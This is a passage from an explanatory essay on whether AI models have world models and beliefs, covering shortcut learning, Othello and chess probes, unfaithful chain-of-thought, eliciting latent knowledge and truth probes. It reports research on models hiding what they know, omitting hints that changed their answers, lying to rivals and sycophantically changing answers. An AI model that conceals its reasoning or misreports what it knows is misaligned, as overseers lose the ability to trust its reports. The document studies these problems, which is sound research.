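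To test whether the difference in pneumonia rates caused the problem, the researchers put together five sets of 20,000 patients, each with half its patients from each hospital. Overall, 5 per cent of the patients in each set had pneumonia, but the rates at the two hospitals varied from set to set. The researchers trained a network on each set.

| Pneumonia rate at Mount Sinai | Pneumonia rate at the NIH | AUC at the training hospitals | AUC in Indiana |
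|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |

The networks' ranking in Indiana was the exact reverse of their ranking at the hospitals where they were trained. The Indiana data contain only 39 images with pneumonia, so the individual figures are uncertain.

Using a system only at the hospital where it was trained doesn't remove the risk. A network could also distinguish Mount Sinai's emergency department images from those taken on its wards, where pneumonia was more common. Some shortcuts would even work at every hospital. Doctors treat a collapsed lung with a chest tube, so a network may learn to detect the tube. It would then do well on stored images from any hospital but miss untreated patients, who most need a diagnosis. Game-playing agents can likewise learn to pursue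 something that merely coincided with their goal in training.

### Answers about missing pictures

More recent models can answer many medical questions about an image without seeing it. In *The Illusion of Readiness*, Gu, Fu and colleagues (2025) collected 175 multiple-choice questions that clinicians agreed nobody could answer without the image. OpenAI's GPT-5 got 66 per cent right with the images and 38 per cent without them. Random guessing would give 20 per cent.

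The researchers then replaced the wrong options with options from unrelated questions, which should make the questions easier. GPT-5's score rose to 91 per cent with the images but fell to 20 per cent without them. GPT-5 had apparently relied on familiar combinations of questions and options, some of which it may have memorised from the internet.

For 40 questions, Gu and colleagues also replaced the image with one that made a different option correct. GPT-5's score fell from 83 to 52 per cent. Some of the new images may have been harder to interpret, and GPT-5 still chose the option that matched the new image about half the time, so it does use images, but less than its original score suggests.

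*Mirage* (Asadi et al., 2026) found that leading models readily write detailed descriptions, including signs of disease, of medical images they were never given. One model got the top score on a standard set of questions about chest X-rays without seeing any images. When the researchers told models that there was no image and asked them to guess, scores fell markedly.

A model that answers correctly without an image may still use the image when it has one. *Mirage Probes* (2026) notes that nobody can tell from an answer alone whether the model used the image. Comparing answers with and without the image gives only indirect evidence.

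### Everyday reasoning

In *Wrong for the Right Reason?*, Studdiford and Lupyan (2025) gave language models and people problems about everyday situations. The language models sometimes answered correctly for the wrong reason. They also sometimes made serious mistakes because they applied the wrong model of the situation, often in the same ways as people.

Their larger study, *Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (2026), compared 46 models with 142 people. In one problem, a painting is north of Ali, Ali turns around, and the question is where the painting is now. It is still north, because turning around doesn't move the painting. People got 58 per cent of such problems right when the objects were nearby and 64 per cent when they were distant things such as cities, although the same reasoning solves both. Overall, people scored 71 per cent, GPT-5.2 87 per cent and DeepSeek-R1 90 per cent. These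 two models' mistakes resembled people's less closely than those of some weaker models did.

Changing one word could greatly change people's answers. When told that coffee is on the table and Ali turns on the stove, 79 per cent of people correctly said that the coffee gets colder. When the coffee was replaced by stew, fewer than 1 per cent said that the stew gets colder. Some of the other answers may not be mistakes in reasoning, since a reader could sensibly assume that Ali is about to heat the stew. But the text doesn't mention heating the stew, so that assumption comes from what people know about stew.

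Studdiford and Lupyan then looked inside models whose weights are public, concentrating on attention heads, the parts that carry information between places in a text. Some heads responded mainly to the relation in a problem, such as "north of" or "south of", and others mainly to the objects, such as a painting or a mountain. Switching off the heads that responded to objects made the models' answers much less like people's. Switching off the heads that responded to relations had less effect than switching off heads at random.

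The models therefore contained information about the abstract relations, but their human-like answers depended more on the particular objects. This experiment provides no direct evidence about GPT-5.2, because the researchers couldn't examine its internals.

### Do the mistakes agree?

A model's mistakes can be better evidence about its world model than its right answers. Right answers agree with one another because they all match the facts, even if each comes from a different source. If wrong answers also agree, they probably have a common source. For example, a model that relies on a single internal map and places Madrid too far north should also underestimate Madrid's distance from Paris.

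In *World Models and Consistent Mistakes in LLMs*, Wolfram and Schein (2025) found that OpenAI's GPT-4o made the same mistakes when they reworded a question or translated it into another language. But when they asked for the same information in a substantially different way, it often gave conflicting answers. GPT-4o seems to have stable false beliefs about some questions, but it does not seem to draw all its answers from a single world model. Similarly, the orbit network's predictions of force fitted a different formula in each sample.

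Rewording can also cause errors. In *PRAGWORLD*, Vashistha, Bibhuti and colleagues (2026) made small changes to conversations and asked ten language models yes-or-no questions about them. The models struggled to stay accurate, partly because they lost track of the people and things in the conversation.

### Correct results from flawed proofs

In mathematics, a grader can check the written steps as well as the final answer. *Solving Inequality Proofs with Large Language Models* (Sheng, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) did this for problems such as finding the largest constant that keeps an inequality true. Language models checked each solution for errors such as gaps in the logic, faulty calculations and general conclusions drawn from a few special cases. Fewer than 10 per cent of the solutions by OpenAI's o1 had a correct answer and no such errors. One model's score fell by 65.5 percentage points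 when the steps counted too.

A simple problem shows how a bad argument can give a good answer. Suppose the task is to find the largest *C* for which

*a*² + *b*² ≥ *C* · *ab*

for all positive *a* and *b*. Trying *a* = *b* gives *C* = 2, which is correct. But this shows only that *C* cannot be larger than 2, not that 2 works for every *a* and *b*. The same habit fails on a harder problem, which asks for the smallest *C* for which

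*a*⁴ + *b*⁴ + *C* · *a*²*b*² ≥ 6*ab*(*a*² + *b*²)

Here, trying *a* = *b* gives 10, but the correct answer is 11, because the hardest case to satisfy is when one number is about 2.6 times the other.

The models in that study are now several generations old, so the figures are a poor guide to current ability. The distinction still matters wherever training or testing checks only the final answer. A computer can check every step of a formal proof, but even a valid proof doesn't show how the model found it.

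### How Claude added 36 and 59

Anthropic's *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) compared what a model did with the model's own account of it. The researchers traced which internal components affected the output when Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. Two calculations ran in parallel. One estimated the sum at about 92, and the other worked out that the sum ends in 5 because the two numbers end in 6 and 9. Together they gave 95.

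This method is unusual but sound if the estimate is close enough. Numbers that end in 5 are ten apart, so an estimate that is off by less than 5 leaves only one candidate. An estimate of 89 would give 85 instead of 95. A system that relied on these two calculations alone would tend to make errors of exactly 10, which are rare for someone who adds the digits correctly and remembers to carry.

When the researchers asked Claude how it had got the answer, it described the method that schools teach, which is to add 6 and 9 to get 15, carry the 1, and add the tens to get 9. That method is valid and gives 95, but Claude hadn't used it.

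Claude's explanation of how it adds probably differs from its actual method because it learned to explain addition from text in which people explain it, but learned to add because adding correctly improved its predictions. Training didn't require the two to match. A model's statements are not its beliefs, so the explanation is not good evidence that Claude had a false belief about its own workings.

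### When the steps come first

Claude gave its explanation after the answer. Current models often write out their reasoning before they answer. This text can affect the answer because it becomes part of the model's input, but it doesn't always. *How Likely Do LLMs with CoT Mimic Human Reasoning?* (2024) found that when the written steps of an addition were wrong, the answer was still right more than 60 per cent of the time, and 74 per cent of the time for GPT-4. If the answers had followed from the steps, most of them would have been wrong.

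In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic measured how often a model's written reasoning leaves out something that changed its answer. They asked models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a professor favours one of the options. When the hint led a model to switch to the suggested option, they checked whether its reasoning mentioned the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in 25 per cent of these cases and DeepSeek-R1 in 39 per cent.

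These figures apply to one kind of influence on models from early 2025. A model can easily follow a hint without writing anything about it, but on a problem too hard to solve without written steps, it has to write out more of the reasoning that matters. So although a hint's absence from the written reasoning is weak evidence that the hint had no effect, the results don't mean that three-quarters of all written reasoning is false.

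### People do this too

One reply is that people also rely on patterns and give false accounts of their reasons. In *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson describe asking shoppers to choose the best of four identical pairs of stockings. The shoppers chose the rightmost pair almost four times as often as the leftmost, but none gave its position as a reason.

Studdiford and Lupyan found something similar in their problems about everyday situations. When they repeated questions that people had got wrong, people tended to make the same mistakes again, and some wrote justifications for them. The researchers also cite earlier work in which people who could state the rule for even numbers often mistook 798 for an odd number. They argue that if mistakes like these proved that a system doesn't really reason, people wouldn't reason either.

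This is a good reply to anyone who thinks relying on patterns rules out reasoning. It is less helpful for deciding whether to trust a model, because models and people don't always rely on the same patterns. McCoy and colleagues also gave their test to 95 online workers, who got 77 per cent of the misleading pairs right and 75 per cent of the others. Word overlap evidently didn't cause their mistakes. A supervisor who tried to predict BERT's errors from the sentences that confuse people would have missed the pattern.

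## What probes of board-game models show

Correct behaviour can come from an accurate world model, a shortcut or a list of stored answers, so researchers also look inside the network. Board games suit this work because a short program can calculate the true position after any sequence of moves. Researchers need to find out separately whether they can decode the board from the network's internal activity, whether the network uses that information to choose its moves, and whether the information is complete enough for tasks the network wasn't trained on.

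### How a probe works

A transformer processes its input in layers, and its activity at each layer is a long list of numbers. To build a probe for one square of the board, a researcher runs the trained transformer on many games and records its activity and the square's contents after each move. The probe learns to predict the contents from the activity, while the transformer stays unchanged. The researcher then tests the probe on examples left out of the probe's training.

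A linear probe multiplies each number by a fixed weight for each possible answer, adds up the results and picks the answer with the highest total. A nonlinear probe is a small neural network that can do intermediate calculations first.

A probe can score well because the network has already worked out the answer or because the probe works it out from the raw input. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed distinguishing these cases by giving the same kind of probe a second task that it can only memorise. They trained probes to read each word's part of speech from the language model ELMo. For the control task, they randomly assigned one of 45 tags to every word in the vocabulary, and the probe had to give that tag wherever the word appeared.

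The linear probe was right 97.2 per cent of the time on the real task and 71.2 per cent on the control task. A nonlinear probe scored 97.3 per cent on the real task and 92.8 per cent on the control. Because it could memorise arbitrary tags almost as well as it could name parts of speech, its high score on the real task is weak evidence about ELMo. When Hewitt and Liang cut the nonlinear probe's intermediate layer from 1,000 units to 10, its control score fell to 80.6 per cent and its score on the real task hardly changed.

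Control tasks also have flaws. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) argues that they remove the ambiguity of real language. "Love" can be a noun or a verb, but in a control task it has only one random tag, so a lookup table is the best solution. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found that scores on control tasks dropped substantially when the network had random weights, so the scores depend on the network as well as the probe. The same difficulties affect probes that look for what a language model represents as true.

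### Reading the Othello board

In Othello, two players take turns placing discs on a 64-square board. Each new disc must trap at least one opposing disc in a straight line between itself and another disc of the player's colour, and the trapped discs then change colour. A disc's colour can therefore depend on the whole game so far.

In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained an eight-layer transformer on 20 million games of random legal moves. Its input was only the names of the squares played, as arbitrary tokens, with no information about the rules or the board. After training, its top prediction for the next move was illegal only 0.01 per cent of the time, compared with 93 per cent before. Memory can't explain this, because when the researchers removed every training game that began with one particular opening move out of the four possible, the error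 rate on unseen games was still only 0.02 per cent.

They then trained probes to classify each square as black, white or empty. Linear probes misclassified at least 20 per cent of squares at every layer, while the best nonlinear probe misclassified 1.7 per cent. On a network with random weights, nonlinear probes misclassified at least 25 per cent, so they couldn't recover the board from just any encoding of the moves.

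In *LLMs and World Models, Part 2*, Mitchell explains that she was unimpressed at first because the model's internal activity might be only a compressed list of the moves, from which a powerful probe could calculate the board itself. A researcher could check this with a control task, such as training the same probe to predict the board under invented rules for flipping discs. If it did just as well, the probe, rather than the model, would be working out the board.

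*Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg, 2023) greatly weakened the objection by showing that linear probes can recover the board. Their accuracy rose from 75 to 99.6 per cent when they classified each disc as belonging to the player about to move or to the opponent, instead of as black or white.

The network records discs as "mine" and "yours", so the same activity indicates a black disc on one turn and a white disc on the next. A linear probe for disc colour can't adjust to this because its weights are fixed. It can still identify empty squares, which make up about half the board on average. If it guessed the colour of the rest, it would be right about 75 per cent of the time overall.

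Mitchell and some collaborators tried to disprove this result and failed. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) found very similar board features in seven different language models trained on Othello. Their method needs no labelled boards and reached up to 99 per cent accuracy.

### Changing the board inside the network

To test whether the network uses the information a probe finds, researchers change the network's activity and see whether the output changes to match.

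Suppose a row contains a black disc, a white disc and an empty square, in that order, and it is black's turn. Black can play in the empty square because that traps the white disc. If a researcher changes the network's record of the white disc to black, the move becomes illegal on the recorded board, unless it traps discs in another direction. A network that uses this record should then stop predicting the move.

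Li and colleagues made changes of this kind in 1,000 positions. They adjusted the network's activity in small steps until the nonlinear probe's output matched the new board, and repeated this at each later layer because the network partly reversed the change. They then compared the network's top predictions with the legal moves on the new board, counting both wrong and missing moves. The network averaged 0.12 errors per position, compared with 2.68 when they left its activity unchanged.

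The same test on 1,000 boards that no legal game can produce gave an average of 0.06 errors per board. The training data contained none of these boards, so the network must have computed the legal moves from its record of the squares.

Nanda and colleagues needed only a simple addition:

new activity = old activity + α · *d*

Here *d* is the list of weights that the linear probe uses for "mine", "yours" or "empty", and α sets the size of the change. Changing a disc's owner this way left an average of 0.10 errors, and erasing a disc left 0.02.

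However, the network doesn't depend on its encoded board alone. From about the middle of the game, it often had all the legal moves right at a layer before the full board could be decoded. As the board fills up, an empty square is increasingly likely to be a legal move, so simpler cues may be enough. Yet changing the encoded board still altered the predictions in the second half of the game, with an average of 0.11 errors, compared with 1.99 without the change. Nanda and colleagues suggest that the network may make a rough prediction first and then use the board to refine it.

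### A board built from small rules

The network has only eight layers, so it can't work out the position the way a person would, by replaying a game of up to 60 moves one move at a time.

*OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics*, an interim report from a research training programme in 2024, describes the small local rules that the network seems to use instead. Under one rule, if the opponent has just played A4 and there are discs on B4 and C4, the network marks B4, C4 and D4 as the opponent's. This is a reasonable guess, because the move must have trapped something and may well have trapped discs along that row, but it is wrong if the trapped discs lay in another direction. The network then reaches the right board only in later layers, where other rules correct the error.

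The network also appears to choose moves using local patterns. Any of 1,036 arrangements of discs along a line can make a move legal. For about three-quarters of them, the researchers found a single unit that detects, almost without error, a group of arrangements including that one. Switching off one of these units in the middle layers lowered the probability of the corresponding move by only 1.5 per cent on average. Other units respond to how many moves have been played, which helps because corners are rarely legal early in the game.

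Mitchell compares the result to Ptolemy's epicycles, which were accurate but cumbersome and hard to adapt. She points out that the network couldn't switch to a board of 100 squares. That is partly because its vocabulary has no names for the extra squares.

A commenter on the report questioned whether local rules really differ from a proper algorithm. An ordinary program for finding legal moves also makes a long series of local checks. If a computer made them all at once, an observer without the source code might see only a mass of unrelated rules. The researchers could not rule out that the network also contains a single compact algorithm.

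An inspector would underestimate the network by judging it on a single rule, but could not tell from the decoded board alone in which positions its rules might fail.

### When the board is good enough for one task

Li and colleagues also trained a network on games from Othello championships. Its top move was illegal 5 per cent of the time, and the best probe misclassified 9.4 per cent of squares, or six on a typical board. In their study of the taxi networks, Vafa and colleagues compared this network with the one trained on random games, which they call synthetic.

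In the compression test, when two openings led to the same board, the synthetic network allowed the same continuations after both in 98 per cent of cases, while the championship network almost never did. This comparison may be a little unfair to the championship network, because the order of moves could reveal something about the players, which would be a good reason to predict different moves from the same position.

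The championship network's results in the Othello version of the detour experiment are harder to explain away. The table shows the percentage of games with no illegal moves. The number before the slash is for random replacements, and the number after it is for adversarial ones.

| Training games | None replaced | 1% of moves | 10% of moves | 25% of moves | 50% of moves |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
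| Championship | 100 | 66 / 70 | 5 / 1 | 1 / 1 | 1 / 0 |
| Synthetic | 100 | 99 / 98 | 97 / 99 | 97 / 96 | 99 / 97 |

If each move has a 1 per cent chance of being replaced by a forced one, about 55 per cent of 60-move games have no forced moves. The championship network therefore completed at most about a third of the games with forced moves. The shortest-path taxi network was as fragile, even though a linear probe could find the taxi's location 91 per cent of the time.

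The failure may be due more to the amount of data than to expert play. The championship network learned from about 112,000 games, while the synthetic network learned from 20 million.

In the later study that included the orbit network, Vafa and colleagues took networks trained to predict Othello moves and fine-tuned them on a new task, drawing the whole board. One design, called Mamba, often got some discs wrong but still produced a board with exactly the right set of legal moves.

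A network can mistake a disc's colour and still list every legal move, because many discs don't affect which moves are legal at a given moment. For example, a disc in a full corner of the board may lie on no line that ends in a playable square. But the network may then be wrong about who is winning.

They also repeated the random-label test they had used for the marker on a line, this time with Othello boards. On the same scale from 0 to 1, the transformer scored 0.70 for giving the same board the same label and 0.62 for telling different boards apart. A transformer with no previous training on Othello scored 0.71 and 0.84, so learning to predict moves had given the network no advantage.

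The lower score for telling boards apart doesn't necessarily mean that the network represents the board poorly. Random labels don't push a network to separate two boards that differ by one disc. The consistency score is stronger evidence, because a network that relied only on an accurate board would treat identical boards alike.

The networks were more likely to confuse two boards if the same moves were legal on both. Vafa and colleagues conclude that the networks tend to group boards by their legal moves. Boards with the same legal moves may also be alike in other ways that make them easier to confuse. But the networks that did better on these measures also did better on practical tasks, such as judging which colour has more discs, although the comparison covers only five network designs.

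### Chess against an opponent looking for mistakes

Random forced moves may miss a network's worst errors. In *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*, Balogh and Jelasity (2026) searched for these errors deliberately. They trained 24 transformers, using six sets of chess games and four training methods. On ordinary test games, the networks made legal moves between 94.65 and 99.98 per cent of the time.

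Each network then played black against a program that always made legal moves. The program won if the network made an illegal move or wrongly declared the game over. The strongest version of the program chose the legal move after which the network gave the highest probability to an illegal reply.

Every network made errors, and most failed in nearly every game against the strongest program. The table shows the percentage of games in which two of the networks failed. The first network's games began from openings in its training data, and the second's began after each player had made 30 random moves.

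| How white chose its moves | Trained on 10 million random games | Trained on 16 million human games |
|---|---|---|
| To make an illegal reply most likely | 97.2 | 86.4 |
| At random | 67.3 | 49.5 |
| To make the probe's board as wrong as possible | 54.1 | 24.5 |
| The move the network thought least likely | 51.6 | 37.4 |
| The legal move the network thought most likely | 17.2 | 35.1 |

These figures look worse than the rates of legal moves because one mistake makes the whole game count as a failure. A player whose moves are legal 99.85 per cent of the time will make at least one illegal move in about 7 per cent of 50-move games. Besides illegal moves, the failures included declaring the game over too soon, which accounted for about half of the first network's failures against the strongest program.

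Against the strongest program, the network trained on human games failed in just under 40 per cent of games from familiar openings and 86 per cent after random openings. This suggests that much of its reliability came from staying in familiar positions. Training on human games was not a handicap in itself, because when each network was trained on 500,000 games, the one trained on expert games failed against random moves 82 per cent of the time, compared with 95 per cent for the one trained on random games. More training games helped both kinds of network.

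Many of the networks also stopped playing legally once a game passed 150 moves, the length of the longest game in their training data. Balogh and Jelasity take this as a sign that the networks don't rely on an abstract representation of the board, since the rules don't change after move 150. The way these networks number the positions in a sequence may be part of the cause. Networks that used LLaMA, a newer design that handles these positions differently, sometimes kept playing legally past move 150.

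### Did the chess networks use the board?

Balogh and Jelasity conclude that, in most of their networks, the board they decoded doesn't drive the choice of moves. They give several reasons.

If the networks relied on this board, corrupting it should lead to illegal moves. The program that tried to make the probe's board as wrong as possible did make the probe less accurate, but it was worse than random play at causing illegal moves, as the table shows. A network following a wrong board would make moves that are legal on that board. But when the program caused illegal moves in networks trained on the larger sets of games, only 2 to 19 per cent of those moves would have been legal on the decoded board.

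The researchers also calculated which small change to the activity would most improve the probe's board and which would most improve the predicted move. The two changes were almost perpendicular, so the one that most improved the board would have almost no effect on the move, and vice versa.

This evidence is less direct than the Othello experiments because Balogh and Jelasity never changed the activity to see whether the moves changed. Their probe also read the last layer, where the only step left is turning the activity into probabilities for the next move. A network could use the board in its middle layers and still carry a trace of it at the end that no longer affects anything. In the Othello network, Li and colleagues got their best results by starting their changes in the middle layers. Also, two long lists of numbers are usually close to perpendicular even when they are chosen at random.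 Changing the activity in the middle layers of a chess network would be a much better test.

Balogh and Jelasity trained half of their networks both to predict moves and to make the board readable by a linear probe. For networks trained on 10 million random games, the extra training raised the probe's accuracy from 95.5 to almost 100 per cent. But the strongest program still made the network fail in 97.6 per cent of games, compared with 97.2 per cent without the extra training.

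## When a model's internal beliefs differ from what it says

Researchers know exactly what a network trained on a board game should represent. Language models cover far more subjects, and asking one what it believes can mislead, because a false statement need not show a false belief. In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) trained a model to write replies that suited a female user while denying, when asked directly, that it knew the user's gender. The most effective way to extract secrets of this kind was to write the start of the model's reply and let it continue.

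A true statement also doesn't necessarily show that the model holds a true belief. If a model has learned to mislead rivals and believes that a bridge is closed when it is actually open, it will tell them the truth by saying that the bridge is open.

### Do language models have stable beliefs?

Under the definition used here, a model has a belief only if that belief helps predict what the model will do. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (Smolin and Wilder, 2026) tested this on nine models, with 500 cases in each of three domains. The models had to decide whether to test patients for chronic kidney disease, identify the werewolf in a hidden-role game, and predict which of two conditions in a social science experiment would give the higher result.

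Each case came with 16 prompts, of which three asked how likely something was and 13 asked for a decision. Most of the decision prompts came in matched sets. For example, one prompt might set a risk threshold of 20 per cent for testing a patient, another might state that missing a case is four times as bad as a needless test, and a third might offer a bet that gains four points if the patient is ill and loses one if not. The right answer to all three is yes if the risk is above 20 per cent. A model that puts the risk at 30 per cent should therefore answer yes to all three, but no if the ratio is two to one, which raises the threshold to a third.

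Smolin and Wilder assumed that a single number *z* between 0 and 1, the model's degree of belief, lies behind all its answers about a case. For each decision, the probability *P* of a yes depends on *z* as follows:

ln [ *P* / (1 − *P*) ] = α + β · ln [ *z* / (1 − *z*) ]

Each prompt has its own α and β, which stay the same for every case. Because β must be positive, a stronger belief can only make a yes more likely. In new cases, the researchers inferred *z* from some of the model's answers and used it to predict the others.

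The measure of success was concordance, the share of comparisons that the predictions put in the right order. Guessing gives 0.5. Capable models scored between 0.8 and 0.95, and weak models scored much lower. Using two numbers for *z* instead of one did not detectably improve the predictions. For the best models, the answer to one question asking for a probability achieved over 90 per cent of the predictive performance of all the other answers combined. Weaker models often needed a higher probability to accept a bet than to make an equivalent decision described in another way.

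This is good evidence that capable models have beliefs in the sense used here, at least about yes-or-no facts in single decisions, but not that those beliefs are true. A model that consistently mistook healthy patients for sick ones could be just as predictable.

Concordance also measures only order, so a model can score well even if its probabilities break the rules of probability. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026) finds that the probabilities models give in separate conversations often break these rules, although stronger models are mostly coherent within one conversation. *Dutch Books for Language Models* (2026) measures such incoherence by the profit a gambler could guarantee. If a model gives a 60 per cent chance of rain and a 60 per cent chance of no rain, a gambler who bets against both at those odds makes 0.1 per unit staked, whether or not it rains.

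A stated probability may also leave out information the model uses. Suppose a model gives many patients the same 20 per cent risk but tends to recommend tests for the ones who turn out to be ill. Its recommendations must then draw on information that the stated figure doesn't contain. *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (2026) turns this into a formal test. Smolin and Wilder applied a similar check to *z* and found that it usually left out little information for capable models.

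Beliefs can also change while a model reasons. Smolin and Wilder had two models write several lines of reasoning about the same case, then asked for a probability several times after each. About half the variation in the answers for a case came from differences between the lines of reasoning. Some of a model's beliefs therefore form during a particular conversation rather than being stored in its weights.

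### The guarded diamond

Asking for a probability helps only if the model reports what it believes. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) examined how to get at information that a model holds internally but does not report. In the paper's example, an AI runs a vault that protects a diamond. One part of the AI, the predictor, forecasts what a camera will show after any sequence of actions. People judge the forecast videos, and the AI carries out the plan whose video looks best to them.

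The best-looking plan might let a robber take the diamond and leave the camera showing a false picture of it. To predict that video correctly, the predictor must somehow represent the tampering. It doesn't need to represent where the diamond went, because the video would look the same regardless.

The natural remedy is to train a reporter, an added component that takes in the predictor's internal activity and answers questions such as whether the diamond is still there. People can supply reliable training answers only for situations they fully understand. Christiano and colleagues describe two reporters that would do equally well in those situations. One is a direct translator, which puts the information in the predictor's internal activity into human terms, and the other is a human simulator, which predicts what a person would conclude from the video and the actions and gives that as its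 answer.

| What happens | What the camera shows | Direct translator: is the diamond there? | Human simulator: is the diamond there? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody touches the diamond | The diamond | Yes | Yes |
| A robber takes it in full view | An empty pedestal | No | No |
| A robber takes it and leaves a false picture | The diamond | No | Yes |

If the training data contain only situations like the first two, they can't show which reporter the training produced. If the people who label the data make mistakes, the human simulator will even score better, because it copies the mistakes.

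One possible solution is for a person to run the vault, tamper with the camera in a way that other people would miss, and then label the result. This would catch a reporter that simulates an ordinary viewer. But a reporter that simulates someone who checks for every trick a human could think of would pass the test, and would fail only when the AI used a trick that no human understands.

Translation is harder if the predictor's concepts are unlike ours. If it records what is at every point in space, the translator only has to find the diamond and check whether that point is inside the vault. If it represents the world as atoms, or in abstractions that people have no words for, the translation may be very long. Simulating a person is no harder in these cases, so training that favours simple reporters could favour the simulator. Christiano and colleagues thought penalising slow reporters was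 more promising, but they found possible counterexamples to that too.

They rejected any method for which they could describe a plausible failure, so their argument shows that these methods aren't guaranteed to work, not that real training will produce a human simulator. Even a perfect translator would only report the predictor's beliefs, so if the predictor were wrong about the diamond, the translator would be wrong too.

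### Searching for truth without labels

Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, tried to do without human answers. Their method, contrast-consistent search, uses the fact that "yes" and "no" can't both be the right answer to a question. It has three steps:

1. Write out each question twice, once with the answer "Yes" and once with "No", and record the model's internal activity for both versions.
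2. Subtract the average activity for all the "Yes" versions from each "Yes" version, and do the same for the "No" versions, so that a probe can't simply detect the last word.
3. Train a probe to turn the activity into two probabilities, *p*₊ that "Yes" is right and *p*₋ that "No" is right, by making the following loss as small as possible on average.

loss = [ *p*₊ − (1 − *p*₋) ]² + [ the smaller of *p*₊ and *p*₋ ]²

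The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. The second keeps the probe from always outputting 0.5, which would make the first term zero. Probabilities of 0.5 and 0.5 give a loss of 0.25, while 0.9 and 0.2 give 0.05, and 1 and 0 give zero.

Averaged over ten sets of questions and five models, the probe was right 71.2 per cent of the time, compared with 67.2 per cent for the models' own answers and 83.7 per cent for a probe trained on the correct answers. When the researchers put a series of wrong answers in the prompt, the accuracy of one model, UnifiedQA, fell from 80.4 to 70.9 per cent, but the probe's stayed above 80 per cent. The probe's training loss doesn't determine which of its two groups of answers is the true one, so the researchers used whichever labelling gave the higher score.

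Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that a probe can bring this loss to zero by tracking any property that divides the questions in two, not just truth. For example, the loss is zero if the probe gives *p*₊ = 1 and *p*₋ = 0 for questions with an even number of letters, and the reverse for questions with an odd number.

The proof shows only that such probes are possible, so Farquhar and colleagues also ran experiments to see whether training finds them. They added either "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of prompts about film reviews. Many of the probes then separated the two words perfectly but did no better than chance at telling whether the review was favourable. When the prompt instead gave the opinion of a character called Alice, the probes mostly predicted her opinion. That prompt also said that everyone copies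 Alice's answers, and the probes may only have detected whether two words in the text matched.

In a subtler version that is harder to dismiss, Alice answered some example questions and was always wrong about companies because she dislikes capitalism. On new questions about companies, almost half the probes gave the answer Alice would have given, although they were accurate on other topics. Alice's opinions are as consistent as the facts, so adding more consistency rules to the loss wouldn't necessarily exclude probes that predict her opinions. Such probes are much like a reporter that simulates a human.

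Labels help if people know the right answers to some questions. In an early test, *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models* (Mallen, Brumley and colleagues, 2023) fine-tuned models to answer correctly when the prompt contained the name Alice and to make systematic errors when it contained Bob. In arithmetic, for instance, the first digit of Bob's sums was one too high, as in 25 + 31 = 66.

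The researchers trained probes only on prompts with Alice, where the truth and the model's answer agree, then tested them on prompts with Bob. The best method recovered 89 per cent of the gap in performance between untruthful and truthful contexts, and 75 per cent when the test questions were also harder than those in training. On the harder questions, contrast-consistent search recovered 54 per cent, but only 15 per cent when they trained it on prompts with both names. These models had at most 12 billion weights, and a single name in the prompt triggered their errors, so the results may not carry over to larger models that mislead for other reasons.

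### Truth probes on new kinds of data

Researchers have since tested many probes trained on statements labelled true or false, with mixed results. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) finds that probes trained on simple facts did better on a standard set of exam questions than probes trained on those questions. But *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (2025) finds that probes carry over between tasks that require recalling facts and often fail on other kinds of task. In medicine, *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (2026) reports that switching between formal and informal language does little harm, while moving from one set of exam questions to another can make a probe fail.

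Part of the disagreement comes from which layers researchers probe. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026), probes trained on simple statements at certain early layers had an AUC of about 0 on negated statements, meaning they ranked nearly every false statement above the true ones. An early layer may encode the link between "Paris" and "France" but not yet the effect of the word "not". Probes on the middle layers handled negation well.

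A probe can fail because the model has lost the information or because the model now represents it differently. Training a new probe on the new data can help to show which. *A Robust Evaluation of Probe Robustness* (2026) finds that new probes still work well after a change of task, so the information must still be there. Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, got a different result when they kept the facts the same and changed the wording. They tested ten models on statements with typos, unusual word order or translation into French and Spanish. The more unfamiliar the text was to the model, the worse the probes did, even though the researchers had trained them on the altered text. This also happened with exam questions that the model had answered correctly in their original form. What the model represents as true therefore seems to depend partly on wording,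 although heavy typos may simply make a statement hard to read.

Probes detect some kinds of lie poorly. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) trained probes on five kinds of truth, including definitions, facts about the world and events in fiction. Each probe worked well on the other four kinds. But when the model changed its answer to agree with a user who claimed to be an expert, the probes did little better than chance, with an AUC of about 0.55. A probe trained on all the data, including these sycophantic lies, did well on every kind. The model therefore has a general signal for truth, but the researchers needed examples of sycophantic lies to find it.

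It is also unclear whether the model uses that signal. When Ying and colleagues strengthened it inside the model, the model's answers became slightly worse, while strengthening signals specific to one kind of truth improved them. If the model doesn't use the signal, the signal is not a belief in the sense used here.

*The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) shows how a probe can fail completely even when the truth is easy to read from the model. A model learned to report a secret number, 0 or 1, correctly to an ally and falsely to a rival. A probe trained only on conversations with allies had an AUC of 0.006 on conversations with rivals, meaning its scores were almost perfectly reversed. With allies, the true number and the answer the model should give are always the same, so the training data can't determine which of them the probe will track. A probe trained on both kinds of conversation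 had an AUC of 1.

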